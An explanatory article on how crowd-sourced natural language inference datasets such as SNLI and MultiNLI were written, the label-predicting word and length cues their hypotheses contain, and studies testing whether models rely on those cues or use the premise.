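# Annotation artifacts in crowd-sourced natural language inference datasets and why they limit gains from external knowledge

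## What is natural language inference, and how were its large datasets written?

Natural language inference (NLI) is a task in computational linguistics in which a program labels the relation between two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. The label is entailment if the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradiction if the premise rules it out, and neutral if neither is true. An older name for the task is recognizing textual entailment (RTE).

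"Follows" has a looser meaning here than in logic. Under the usual definition, a text entails a hypothesis if people who read the text would typically infer that the hypothesis is most likely true. This definition goes back to the PASCAL RTE challenges, a series of research competitions in the 2000s, and it lets readers draw on ordinary background knowledge as well as the text.

*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta et al., 2018) gives an example from the best-known dataset. The premise is "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock." The hypothesis "There are at least three people on a loading dock" is labeled entailment, because a woman and two men make three people. "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family" is neutral, because the premise does not give her reason for selling them. "A woman is not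 taking money for any of her sticks" is a contradiction, because selling the sticks means taking money for them. Even these easy examples require simple arithmetic and some knowledge of what selling is.

NLI appeals to researchers because it isolates understanding. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, argued that translation and question answering mix the problem of meaning with other hard problems, whereas a program that does NLI well needs only a good representation of what the sentences mean. That representation must still handle many aspects of meaning, including tense, quantity, belief and ambiguity. NLI is also simple to score. Accuracy is the share of test pairs that the program labels correctly, and with three equally common labels, random guessing is right about a third of the time.

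### The Stanford corpus

Before 2015, the available datasets were too small to train neural networks on. The RTE challenge sets had fewer than a thousand examples each. SICK, a 2014 dataset, had 4,500 training pairs, and its partly automatic construction introduced some spurious patterns. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI). It has 570,152 pairs, about a hundred times as many as any earlier resource of its type, and people wrote every sentence in it.

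They got that many by elicitation, which means showing a worker a premise and a label and asking for a hypothesis that fits. The premises were captions from Flickr30k, an existing collection of about 160,000 captions for some 30,000 photos. About 2,500 workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, wrote the hypotheses. Each worker saw a caption but never the photo, and wrote three new captions for the photo: one that was definitely a true description, one that might be true, and one that was definitely false. Workers were to use "only the caption and what you know about the world."

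The instructions included an example. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", a worker could write "There are animals outdoors" as the true description, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" as the possible one, and "The pets are sitting on a couch" as the false one, with a note that dogs cannot run and sit at once. An FAQ page gave advice on length and complexity, and warned against reusing one sentence for many captions, which a few workers had done. There was no minimum length, and hypotheses average 8.3 words and punctuation marks, compared with 14.1 for the premises. Bowman and colleagues observed that hypotheses tended to be as short as possible while still allowing a clear judgment.

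Each worker had three boxes to fill, one per label, and made up a sentence to fit each label instead of judging pairs of existing sentences. This guaranteed equal numbers of the three labels, but it also meant that any difference between how people write true and false captions would appear in the data.

A check by Bowman and colleagues showed that most of the pairs were individually sound. They had four more workers label each of about a tenth of the pairs, usually drawing on a closed group of about 30 trusted workers. With the original writer's label, each pair then had five votes, and any label with at least three became the "gold" label that models have to match. About 98% of the checked pairs got a gold label, 58% were unanimous, and the gold label matched the writer's intended label 91% of the time. Agreement was weakest on neutral pairs.

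### The same-event rule

Some pairs have no correct label until someone decides whether both sentences describe the same event. Bowman and colleagues give the example of the premise "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" and the hypothesis "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean." The pair is a contradiction if both sentences describe the same sinking, but neutral if they may describe different ones.

If we don't assume that two sentences describe the same event, almost nothing counts as a contradiction except a clash between universal claims. If we do assume it, unrelated sentences can count as contradictions. For example, "Ruth Bader Ginsburg was appointed to the US Supreme Court" would contradict "I had a sandwich for lunch today", because no single event could be both.

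SNLI treats both sentences as descriptions of the same event. To keep silly cases rare, it relies on the photo, which fixes one scene and one point of view for both sentences. A worker whose caption mentions a dog lying in the grass can safely assume that this is the most prominent dog in the photo, and probably the only one, so a sentence that puts the dog somewhere else is a contradiction. The instructions never state this rule, but they imply it by asking for another caption for the same photo.

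Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018) explain in *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences* that, because SNLI assumes both sentences describe the same event, two sentences that differ by a single mutually exclusive term count as contradictory. For example, "The president visited Alabama" contradicts "The president visited Mississippi." The same pair would be neutral in the older RTE datasets, which do not assume a shared event. Predicting an SNLI label can therefore depend on knowing that two words are mutually exclusive.

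### MultiNLI and SciTail

Photo captions describe concrete scenes, which limits what SNLI can test. Williams and colleagues complained that its hypotheses are short and simple, that time (*yesterday*), belief (*know*) and obligation (*should*) rarely come up, and that the best models were already within a few points of human accuracy. Their own corpus, MultiNLI, has 433,000 pairs whose premises come from ten genres of American English, including telephone calls, travel guides, fiction, government documents and the report of the 9/11 commission. Only five of the genres appear in the training data. The "matched" test set uses those five and the "mismatched" set uses the other five, so researchers can measure how well a model handles genres it was not trained on.

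MultiNLI collected hypotheses in almost the same way as SNLI. For each line of text, one of 387 workers wrote one sentence that was definitely correct about the situation, one that might be correct and one that was definitely incorrect, with the wording of the request adapted to the genre. MultiNLI's pairs are harder, though. In the MultiNLI paper's tests, ESIM, a neural network then roughly tied for the best SNLI score, reached 86.7% on SNLI but only about 72% on MultiNLI. Some pairs require outside knowledge. For example, one pairs the premise "I am a lacto-vegetarian" with the hypothesis "I enjoy eating cheese too much to abstain from dairy." A reader who does not know that lacto-vegetarians eat dairy products would struggle to judge the pair. Its gold label is neutral, but one of the workers who checked it chose entailment.

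Khot, Sabharwal and Clark (2018) built SciTail differently because they wanted pairs in which neither sentence had been written for the task. For each hypothesis, they combined a multiple-choice science question and its correct answer into a statement, such as "Stems transport water to other parts of the plant through a system of tubes." For premises, they retrieved sentences, mostly from the web, that shared words with the question and answer. One, about water moving through thin, hollow tubes in the wood of a tree, entails this hypothesis. Another, from instructions for an experiment in which someone cuts plant stems and pushes them into tubing under water, contains most of the hypothesis's words but doesn't support it.

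Crowd workers only judged these pairs. Five workers marked each sentence as complete support, partial support or unrelated, and Khot and colleagues kept the cases where at least four agreed. They labeled complete support as entailment and unrelated as neutral, and discarded the pairs marked partial support. They had also planned a contradiction label but abandoned it because a pilot found so few contradictions. The final dataset has 27,026 pairs, of which 10,101 are entailment and 16,925 are neutral. A program that always answers "neutral" gets 60.3% of the test pairs right, so SciTail and SNLI scores are not directly comparable.

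Crowd workers did write part of SciTail, since 1,649 of its 1,834 questions come from SciQ, a crowd-sourced collection of science questions. But those workers were writing quiz questions and had no entailment label to write for.

### Wheat, corn and tinsel

If readers use background knowledge to understand a text, a program presumably needs some too. It can learn part of that knowledge from the training pairs, but the rest has to be external knowledge, meaning facts from outside the task's training data. In this literature, those facts come mostly from two resources.

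WordNet is a dictionary for programs (Miller, 1995). It groups English words into sets of synonyms and links the sets by relations of meaning, such as opposite, part and kind. For example, a program can follow the "kind" links from sugar maple to maple, then to tree, then to plant. In 1995 WordNet had more than 118,000 word forms.

ConceptNet holds looser, everyday facts alongside facts about words. It is a knowledge graph, a network of words and phrases joined by links that name the relation between them. *ConceptNet 5.5* (Speer, Chin and Havasi, 2016) describes a version built from volunteers' contributions, online games that collect common knowledge, Wiktionary and several other sources, including WordNet itself. That version has over 21 million links, in many languages, and a core set of 36 relations. In *Improving Natural Language Inference Using External Knowledge in the Science Questions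 Domain*, Wang, Kapanipathi and colleagues (2018) write that WordNet has a small number of linguistic relations between terms, while ConceptNet may be better suited to tasks that involve common-sense reasoning.

A knowledge graph stores each fact as a triple of head, relation and tail. *Bilinear Fusion of Commonsense Knowledge with Attention-Based NLI Models* (Gajbhiye, Winterbottom and colleagues, 2020) matches the triple (tinsel, IsA, decoration) to an SNLI pair. In the premise, two young girls hang tinsel on a Christmas tree, and the hypothesis is "Two girls are decorating their Christmas tree." The premise doesn't mention decorating, but the triple links tinsel to decoration.

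*Neural Natural Language Inference Models Enhanced with External Knowledge* (Chen, Ling and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard example of why such facts are needed. The premise is "A lady standing in a wheat field" and the hypothesis is "A person standing in a corn field." A lady is a person and the rest of the wording matches, so the label depends entirely on wheat and corn. Since both sentences describe the same event, and a wheat field is not a corn field, the answer is contradiction. But a network that has learned only from labelled pairs may be unable to infer this, perhaps because one of the words never occurs in the training data, or because both occur but never on opposite sides of a pair. It may treat wheat and corn as near-synonyms, or have learned no particular relation between them. WordNet lists both as kinds of cereal, which makes them sister terms and therefore likely to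 be mutually exclusive alternatives. With that information, the model of Chen and colleagues correctly labelled an almost identical SNLI test pair.

The datasets' creators also thought the examples required knowledge. The SNLI instructions invited workers to use their knowledge of the world, and Bowman and colleagues judged that the resulting pairs draw "fairly extensively on commonsense knowledge." Williams and colleagues made a similar remark about MultiNLI.

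But adding knowledge barely raised the scores. When Chen and colleagues gave ESIM access to WordNet, its accuracy on SNLI rose from 88.0% to 88.6%. Glockner and colleagues called the gains from the few such efforts negligible. They asked whether neural networks had made such resources unnecessary, whether the networks had already learned the same knowledge from large training sets, or whether the datasets required less of it.

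The original SNLI paper contained a hint of this. Bowman and colleagues ran an older kind of classifier on several datasets, using only two labels, and then added WordNet and a second lexical resource. Accuracy rose by 7.4 points on SICK and by 2.8 on SNLI. This is only a hint because the enlarged classifier also had new grammatical features, and because accuracy rose by just 2.1 points on RTE-3, one of the small older datasets.

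Several authors have attributed the limited gains from external knowledge to the data. Kapanipathi, Thost and colleagues (2019), in *Infusing Knowledge into the Textual Entailment Task Using Graph Convolutional Networks*, argued that annotation artifacts bias models and make the effect of external knowledge harder to evaluate. These artifacts are patterns that the data collection method leaves in the text and that predict the label. Gururangan and colleagues found that, using them, a classifier could label about 67% of SNLI correctly without seeing a premise. Gajbhiye and colleagues, and later Gajbhiye, Al Moubayed and Bradley (2021) in *ExBERT*, pointed to SNLI's short sentences and narrow range of wording, which they argued limit how much a model can draw from a knowledge graph.

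## How well can a classifier do without reading the premise?

The correct label for a hypothesis depends on its premise. Tsuchiya illustrated this in *Performance Impact Caused by Hidden Bias of Training Data* (2018) with the hypothesis "Two children are swimming in the pool." It is an entailment if the premise describes two boys swimming in the pool, a contradiction if the swimmers are two women, and neutral, in Tsuchiya's labeling, if the premise describes two girls playing basketball. A program that sees only the hypothesis should therefore do no better than one that always gives the most common label.

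Researchers test this with a hypothesis-only baseline, a classifier trained and tested without the premises. They compare its accuracy with that of always guessing the most common label. Any accuracy above that level must come from regularities in the hypotheses. In 2018, three groups independently ran this test on SNLI, and each found that a classifier could get about two-thirds of the labels right.

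### Three classifiers

Tsuchiya's classifier, the simplest, was a Naive Bayes model, which counts how often each word occurs under each label. For a hypothesis with the words x₁ to xₙ, it picks the label y that maximizes P(y) × P(x₁|y) × … × P(xₙ|y), so word order doesn't matter. It labeled 63.3% of SNLI's test pairs correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label.

Gururangan and colleagues used fastText, an off-the-shelf program that treats a sentence as an unordered collection of words and two-word sequences. It scored 67.0% on SNLI. On MultiNLI it scored 53.9% on the matched test set and 52.3% on the mismatched one. The most common label accounts for 35.4% and 35.2% of those sets, respectively. Accuracy fell by less than two points on the mismatched set's unfamiliar genres, so most of what the classifier learned was not specific to a genre.

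The third classifier, from *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018), was a neural network that processes the words in order. It reached 69.0% on SNLI, only two points more than fastText.

Later researchers repeated the test with networks pretrained on large amounts of text. This made little difference on SNLI, where Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, got 70% with one such network, RoBERTa. It made more difference on MultiNLI, where Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, reached 61.7% with a version of Google's T5 model. A hypothesis-only score is therefore a lower bound on how well the label can be predicted from the hypothesis, since a better classifier may score higher.

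### Ten datasets

Poliak and colleagues ran their test on ten datasets, which they grouped by how the hypotheses were produced. In the elicited datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI, people wrote the hypotheses. In the judged datasets, the hypotheses came from other sources, and people only labeled them. The recast datasets are mostly automatic conversions of data from other language tasks. The table gives test-set accuracy, except for MultiNLI, where Poliak and colleagues reported only development-set scores because the test labels were not public.

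| Dataset | Type | Hypotheses | Pairs | Hypothesis-only (%) | Commonest label (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Elicited | New captions for a photo | 550,000 | 69.00 | 34.28 | +34.72 |
| MultiNLI, matched | Elicited | New sentences about a line of text | 425,000 | 55.52 | 35.45 | +20.07 |
| MultiNLI, mismatched | Elicited | As above, in other genres | (same corpus) | 55.18 | 35.22 | +19.96 |
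| SciTail | Judged | Science facts from quiz questions | 25,000 | 66.56 | 60.04 | +6.52 |
| JOCI | Judged | Machine-generated inferences | 30,000 | 62.61 | 57.26 | +5.35 |
| SICK | Judged | Captions altered by rules | 10,000 | 56.87 | 56.87 | 0 |
| MPE | Judged | Simplified photo captions | 10,000 | 42.40 | 42.40 | 0 |
| ADD-1 | Judged | The premise with an adjective added or removed | 5,000 | 85.27 | 85.27 | 0 |
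| SPR | Recast | Template statements about someone or something in an event | 150,000 | 86.57 | 65.44 | +21.13 |
| FN+ | Recast | The premise with words replaced | 150,000 | 61.11 | 57.48 | +3.63 |
| DPR | Recast | The premise with a pronoun spelled out | 3,400 | 49.95 | 49.95 | 0 |

The elicited datasets have some of the largest differences, and SNLI has the largest by far. However, Poliak and colleagues reported no general trend by method of construction, and the sizes of the datasets are another reason to doubt that only elicitation creates cues. All four datasets with a difference of zero have about 10,000 pairs or fewer, and all the larger ones show a gain. On the small datasets, the network gave the most common label every time, possibly because it had too few examples to learn from.

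Tsuchiya's Naive Bayes model gained nothing on SICK, and Tsuchiya suggested that this was because rules, rather than crowd workers, had produced SICK's sentences. SICK and SNLI have similar vocabulary and scenes, but differences in size and label balance could also explain the result. SICK's training set is less than a hundredth the size of SNLI's. More than half of SICK's pairs are neutral, and the classifier answered "neutral" for 4,919 of the 4,927 test pairs. SICK does have cues of some kind, since Gururangan and colleagues cite earlier work in which negation, word overlap and similar features were highly predictive of its labels.

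Comparing only the larger datasets is fairer, and the classifier still gained much more on the elicited ones, where people wrote hypotheses to fit a given label. It gained 20 to 35 points on those datasets and 5 to 7 points on SciTail and JOCI, whose hypotheses were not written that way.

On SciTail, the classifier scored 66.56% on both the development and the test set. The most common label covers 50.4% of the development set and 60.0% of the test set, so the gain over always guessing that label is 16.2 points on the development set and 6.5 on the test set. SciTail also pairs the same hypothesis with several premises, and without the premise a classifier must give all of those pairs the same label. It can still beat the baseline if some hypotheses are supported more often than others, perhaps because good sentences are easier to retrieve for some facts.

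### Cues, grammar and knowledge

A high score alone is not enough to tell what the classifier has learned. The clearest example is SPR, whose hypotheses are statements such as "Experts were sentient" and "The campaign was sentient". The network correctly called the first true and the second false, so it had learned something about experts and campaigns. It scored 86.6% on SPR, beating the best published result at the time, 80.6%, from a model that could read the premise. Poliak and colleagues regarded this as a different category of bias, because a program that uses regularities of the real world is not strictly wrong.

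A classifier could guess FN+ labels from the grammar of the hypothesis. The dataset's makers had produced non-entailed hypotheses by replacing a word with one that was not a paraphrase, which often made the sentence ungrammatical, as in "That is the way the system creations." Poliak and colleagues examined samples of 50 hypotheses and found that 88% of those the network had correctly labeled as entailed were grammatical, compared with only 20% of those it had correctly labeled as not entailed.

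In SNLI, the clues that give away a hypothesis's label are mostly habits of wording, such as "nobody" in contradictions, and hypotheses written by language models also contain clues to their labels, according to *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024).

Newer models make it harder to distinguish cues from knowledge, because they can infer what is missing. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 language models the answer options of multiple-choice questions without the questions. All of them beat chance, and OpenAI's GPT-5 got 55.7% on a set of grade-school science questions. The researchers then read 180 of the reasoning texts that three of the models wrote before answering. Some strategies were shallow, such as picking the "messiest" number, but more often the models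 recalled facts, ruled out false options or guessed the missing question. When a model guessed the question and then answered correctly, its guess matched the real question in meaning 83% of the time. These texts may not show how a model reached its answer, and the researchers treat them only as soft evidence. Still, success without the full input does not always come from shallow cues. The word-counting classifiers of 2018 could not recall facts or infer missing text, so their scores are easier to interpret.

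### Easy and Hard pairs

If a bag-of-words classifier can label most of SNLI without the premise, models that read both sentences might get much of their accuracy from the same cues. To test this, Gururangan and colleagues split each test set in two. The Easy subset contains the pairs that fastText labeled correctly from the hypothesis alone, and the Hard subset contains the rest. They trained three leading models on the full training sets and scored them on each subset. The models were ESIM, the Decomposable Attention Model (DAM) and the Densely Interactive Inference Network (DIIN).

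| Test set | Model | All pairs (%) | Easy (%) | Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | DAM | 84.7 | 92.4 | 69.4 |
| SNLI | ESIM | 85.8 | 92.6 | 71.3 |
| SNLI | DIIN | 86.5 | 93.4 | 72.7 |
| MultiNLI, matched | DAM | 72.0 | 85.3 | 55.8 |
| MultiNLI, matched | ESIM | 74.1 | 86.2 | 59.3 |
| MultiNLI, matched | DIIN | 77.0 | 87.6 | 64.1 |
| MultiNLI, mismatched | DAM | 72.1 | 85.7 | 56.2 |
| MultiNLI, mismatched | ESIM | 73.1 | 85.2 | 58.9 |
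| MultiNLI, mismatched | DIIN | 76.5 | 86.8 | 64.4 |

Every model did at least 20 points worse on Hard pairs. A third of SNLI's test pairs are Hard, but they account for about two-thirds of ESIM's errors. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that the models rely heavily on cues and that earlier scores had overstated how well they recognize entailment. Tsuchiya used the Naive Bayes model to split SNLI in the same way and tested two simpler networks. One scored 87.8% on easy pairs and 57.8% on hard ones, and the other scored 90.1% and 65.6%.

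The gap is real, but it does not measure how much the models rely on cues, partly because many Easy pairs are probably Easy by luck. Suppose fastText recognized a cue in some share of the pairs and guessed at random on the rest. To reach 67% on SNLI, it would need to recognize a cue in only about half of the pairs, and a quarter of the Easy subset would be lucky guesses. On MultiNLI's matched set, the share with a cue would be about 31%. This model is crude, since real cues vary in strength, but it shows that a classifier can label 67% of SNLI correctly even if far fewer pairs contain a giveaway.

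A model can also solve an Easy pair by valid inference. Gururangan and colleagues point out that the word "animal" may hint at entailment, but a model may also label such a pair correctly by inferring that a dog is an animal.

The Hard scores are evidence that the models use the premise. FastText gets every Hard pair wrong by definition, so a model that had learned only what fastText learned would score zero, whereas ESIM scored 71.3% on SNLI's Hard pairs.

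Pretrained models have since narrowed the gap but not closed it. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) reported in *HypoNLI* that BERT scored 80.3% and RoBERTa 82.7% on the same Hard subset of SNLI, compared with 90.5% and 91.7% on the full test set. They also built a stricter hard set of 327 SNLI test pairs in which every telltale phrase points to a wrong label. RoBERTa got 75.8% of these right, compared with 98.9% of the pairs whose telltale phrases all point to the correct label.

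Some of the remaining gap may have little to do with cues. Ignatev, Santeer and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Learn, Ground*, tested models on samples of just under 300 pairs from each subset. A RoBERTa model fine-tuned for NLI scored 98.9% on Easy pairs and 83.1% on Hard ones. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, scored 96.3% and 85.6%. GPT-4o may have been trained on SNLI, so it could have learned the cues as well. But its biggest drop was on neutral pairs, from 94.3% to 74.3%, and neutral is also the label on which SNLI's human annotators agreed least, so the Hard subset may simply include more debatable pairs.

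Another result from Ignatev and colleagues instead suggests that Hard pairs may be no harder in themselves. One of their methods generates a picture from the premise and ranks the hypotheses by how well they match it. With pictures from the image generator DALL-E 3, its accuracy was almost the same on Easy pairs (70.3%) as on Hard ones (69.1%). But with another image generator the gap was 6.5 points, and the samples were too small for either result to be strong evidence.

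### When the baseline fails

A dataset can contain cues even if a hypothesis-only classifier does no better than chance on it. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) shows this with a version of SNLI in which every hypothesis appears three times, once with each label, and the premise is just the name of the label. "Animals are outdoors", for example, appears with the premise "Entailment" and the label entailment, and again with each of the other two labels. A hypothesis-only classifier can only guess among the three labels, but a model that is also given the premise can get every pair right without understanding anything.

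A premise-only classifier would expose that trick, so Feng and colleagues constructed a second version that defeats both tests. They added one code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis, and the combination gives the label:

| Code word in premise | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| C | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
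| E | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Each code word appears with all three labels, so neither sentence alone helps predict the label. A model that sees both can learn the label for each of the nine code word combinations and ignore the rest of the text.

These datasets are artificial, but Feng and colleagues found a milder case in the real SNLI. Their BERT classifier scored 70.1% from the hypothesis alone. When they also gave it the last noun of the premise, it scored 74.6%, equivalent to solving 15% of the pairs that had been Hard for it. In one of these, the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying" and the extra word was "camera." BERT now correctly answered contradiction, apparently because the training data has many captions of children smiling at a camera. Feng and colleagues call this association an artifact because the word "camera" alone would be useless to a person. One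 could also call the association a fact about photographs, much like the facts the network learned from SPR.

Ignatev and colleagues found a second pattern that the Hard subset does not remove. They ranked hypotheses by how many word sequences each shared with its premise, and labeled the closest match entailment, the next neutral and the last contradiction. This method correctly labeled 39.1% of Easy pairs and 44.6% of Hard pairs, so word overlap is, if anything, slightly more useful on Hard pairs.

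Researchers still treat low scores as evidence that a dataset is sound. *SEA-NLI* (2026) introduces an NLI dataset about Southeast Asian cultures. Two versions of Google's Gemma model scored between 21% and 29% on it without the premise, and the paper concludes that the dataset is robust against simple artifacts and requires reasoning over both sentences. Feng and colleagues warned against inferring from low scores that a dataset requires such reasoning. The scores are also F1, which averages performance over the labels. A model that always gives the same label gets only about 17% F1 when three labels are equally common. A score below 33% could therefore just mean that the models mostly answered "neutral" when they had no premise, which would be a sensible answer.

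### Do full models ignore the premise?

A hypothesis-only classifier is a separate model trained on different input, so its success cannot show what a model does when it has both sentences. Srikanth and Rudinger compare this to teaching people a task from examples that contain giveaways. People who see only part of each example have to use the giveaways, but those who see all of it may still learn to do the task properly.

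The most direct check is to train a model on full pairs and remove the premise at test time. Tsuchiya replaced every word of the premise with a symbol for an unknown word. Two networks still got 66.0% and 56.7% of the easy pairs right, but only about 34% of the hard ones. Ignatev and colleagues replaced each premise with "Something is happening", and RoBERTa got 51.4% of Easy pairs and 28.1% of Hard ones right. Almost any hypothesis is neutral given that premise, so these models were taking answers from the hypothesis. Elazar and colleagues object to tests that remove part of the input, because the model never saw such input in training and its behavior may reflect the strangeness of the input rather than how it handles normal pairs.

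Srikanth and Rudinger avoided this problem by writing new premises. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on SNLI and selected test pairs that either a hypothesis-only version of RoBERTa or a bag-of-words model had labeled correctly, since these were the most likely to contain cues. They kept each hypothesis and edited the premise so that the correct label changed. In one pair, the premise described a girl walking an ox in a green field, and the hypothesis contradicted it by describing her riding the ox in a desert. The new premise put her on the ox in the middle of the Sahara, which made the hypothesis an entailment. A model that relied only on the hypothesis would keep giving the old label.

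They edited 50 pairs for each of the six possible changes of label, 300 in all, and a second annotator labeled the new pairs without seeing the intended answers. A bag-of-words model with access to both sentences got only 16% of them right, so the edits had not introduced simple word cues. RoBERTa's accuracy was much higher:

| Original label | New label | RoBERTa accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Neutral | 76 |
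| Entailment | Contradiction | 76 |
| Neutral | Entailment | 42 |
| Neutral | Contradiction | 78 |
| Contradiction | Entailment | 90 |
| Contradiction | Neutral | 78 |

RoBERTa got about 75% right on another 300 edited examples, from a related task in which a new sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely. Srikanth and Rudinger concluded that models can and do use the premise, and that hypothesis-only baselines are "agnostic warning signs", meaning that a high score shows a model might be ignoring the premise but doesn't prove it.

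This is good evidence that models trained on SNLI don't predict labels from the hypothesis alone, but it doesn't show that cues in the hypothesis are harmless. RoBERTa averaged 73% on the edited SNLI pairs, compared with 91% on the ordinary test set. It did badly when the new premise turned a neutral hypothesis into an entailment, often still predicting "neutral". One would expect this if the wording of neutral hypotheses still influenced it, though the new premises may also have been harder to interpret.

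Elazar and colleagues tested more models and reached a less favorable conclusion. They took pairs that a model had labeled entailment or contradiction and replaced each premise with one from another randomly chosen pair. The new premise was almost always unrelated to the hypothesis, so the model should have changed its answer to neutral. On RTE and on WANLI, a newer NLI dataset, models changed their answers at least 97% of the time. On MultiNLI, the figure ranged from 46.9% to 81.8%. DeBERTa-large, which had the highest ordinary accuracy on MultiNLI (91.3%), kept its answer almost a third of the time.

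SNLI was left out of the premise-swapping experiment because its labels assume that the premise and hypothesis describe the same event. SNLI's captions are so alike that a random premise often seems to describe the same man or woman as the hypothesis, and can then contradict it. In a sample of 50 swapped pairs, only 70% were neutral.

The two studies can be reconciled if a model uses the premise when it bears on the hypothesis and relies on cues when it doesn't. Srikanth and Rudinger's edited premises were about the same scene as the hypothesis, so RoBERTa may have used them, while the random premises were irrelevant. This would also explain the results with blank premises, but it is only a plausible reading because the datasets differ too. Models can also rely on what they learned from their training text. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (2023) found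 that large language models answer "entailment" more often when that text seems to support the hypothesis, even if the premise is random.

High hypothesis-only scores did not reliably predict which models would ignore part of their input. Elazar and colleagues also tested reading-comprehension datasets on which models did very well with only part of the input. Models trained on the complete examples still detected more than 95% of the swaps.

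This behavior was also easy to change. When Elazar and colleagues added pairs with random premises, labeled neutral, to MultiNLI's training data, the share of swaps that T5-large detected rose from 71.5% to 99.7%, and its ordinary accuracy stayed at 89.3%. The improvement may be smaller than it sounds, because a model can pass the swap test just by detecting that two sentences share few words. It could still rely on cues when the premise and hypothesis are about the same thing, as they are in nearly every real pair.

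## What are the cues, and why do crowd workers leave them?

A high hypothesis-only score means that a dataset contains cues, but it doesn't identify them. To find the words responsible, Gururangan and colleagues calculated the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between each word and each label in the training data:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / ( p(word) × p(label) ) ]

The numerator is how often the word and the label occur together, and the denominator is how often they would occur together if they were unrelated. PMI is zero if the two are equal and positive if the numerator is larger. PMI can also be calculated by dividing the share of the word's uses that have the label by the label's share of the dataset, then taking the logarithm. Each label covers about a third of SNLI, so this ratio can't exceed about 3, which limits PMI to about 1.1 with natural logarithms.

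Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, counted the words in the hypotheses of 133,629 SNLI training pairs. "Sleeping" occurred 1,747 times, and 84% of those uses were in contradictions. Dividing 0.84 by one third gives 2.52, and the natural logarithm of that is the word's PMI with contradiction, 0.92. The capitalized word "No" occurred only 134 times, but 93% of its uses were in contradictions, so it has a higher PMI of 1.03.

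Plain PMI overrates rare words, because a word that occurs once gets the highest possible score for its label. Gururangan and colleagues therefore added 100 to the count of every word under every label (add-100 smoothing). In Proebsting and Poliak's sample, smoothing changes "sleeping" from about 1,467 contradictions in 1,747 uses to 1,567 in 2,047, and its PMI falls slightly, to 0.83. "No" goes from about 125 in 134 to 225 in 434, and its PMI drops to 0.44. A word that occurred once would end up near zero, so the words that still rank highest are both common and strongly tied to one label.

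### The cues for each label

Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, counted pairs of neighboring words in SNLI's training hypotheses. The ranking multiplies PMI by the logarithm of how often the word pair occurs with the label, which also holds back rare phrases. Multiplying by the count itself would go too far the other way. The top word pair for contradiction would then be "in the", which occurs 33,127 times but has that label only 42% of the time. These are some of the highest-ranked word pairs:

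| Word pair | Label it favors | Uses | Share with that label (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a human | Entailment | 1,236 | 93 |
| is outdoors | Entailment | 1,554 | 88 |
| an animal | Entailment | 1,185 | 83 |
| at least | Entailment | 386 | 93 |
| tall human | Neutral | 587 | 100 |
| on vacation | Neutral | 403 | 92 |
| first time | Neutral | 458 | 91 |
| for his | Neutral | 1,764 | 83 |
| nobody is | Contradiction | 1,784 | 100 |
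| watching tv | Contradiction | 1,119 | 94 |
| is sleeping | Contradiction | 3,737 | 86 |
| a cat | Contradiction | 1,718 | 85 |

Entailed hypotheses tend to use general words. Gururangan and colleagues suggest that workers replaced "dog" with "animal", "guitar" with "instrument" and "beach" with "outdoors". Workers also seem to have replaced exact numbers with "some" or "at least", and words like "man" and "woman" with "person" or "human". The cue "outdoors" is specific to photo captions. In MultiNLI, the words that most favor entailment, such as "something", "sometimes" and "various", are vague in other ways.

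A neutral hypothesis has to add something that the premise leaves open. Many workers added an adjective ("tall", "sad"), a superlative ("first", "favorite") or a reason, which is why "because" is a cue in MultiNLI. Workers also made the subject more specific. *Dissecting vocabulary biases datasets through statistical testing and automated data augmentation* (Nguyen, 2023) gives the example of the premise "People on a snowy hill" and the neutral hypothesis "The people are women." Adding a single word can change which label a phrase signals. "A human" usually signals entailment because it is so general, but hypotheses containing "tall human" are always neutral in SNLI's training data, since captions rarely mention anyone's height.

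For contradictions, workers often used negation, so "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" are strong cues. Others relied on stock situations. Someone sleeping can't be doing most of the things people do in photos, and "naked" contradicts any description of clothing. Gururangan and colleagues trace the cue "cat" to the many photos of dogs. These contradictions depend on SNLI's rule that both sentences describe the same event. A caption about a running dog rules out a sleeping cat only if the reader assumes that the caption mentions everything important in the photo.

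Several of these habits appear in the five randomly chosen pairs that Bowman and colleagues printed when they introduced SNLI. One premise describes a man inspecting a uniform, and its contradiction is "The man is sleeping". Another describes a soccer game with several male players, and it entails "Some men are playing a sport". A third describes a smiling woman in a costume, and the neutral hypothesis describes a happy woman in a fairy costume.

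Length is also a cue. In SNLI, the median neutral hypothesis has 9 tokens (words and punctuation marks), while 60% of entailed hypotheses have 7 or fewer. About half of the hypotheses with at least 12 tokens are neutral, and about half of those with 5 or fewer are entailed. The pattern is weaker in MultiNLI, possibly because it covers a variety of genres.

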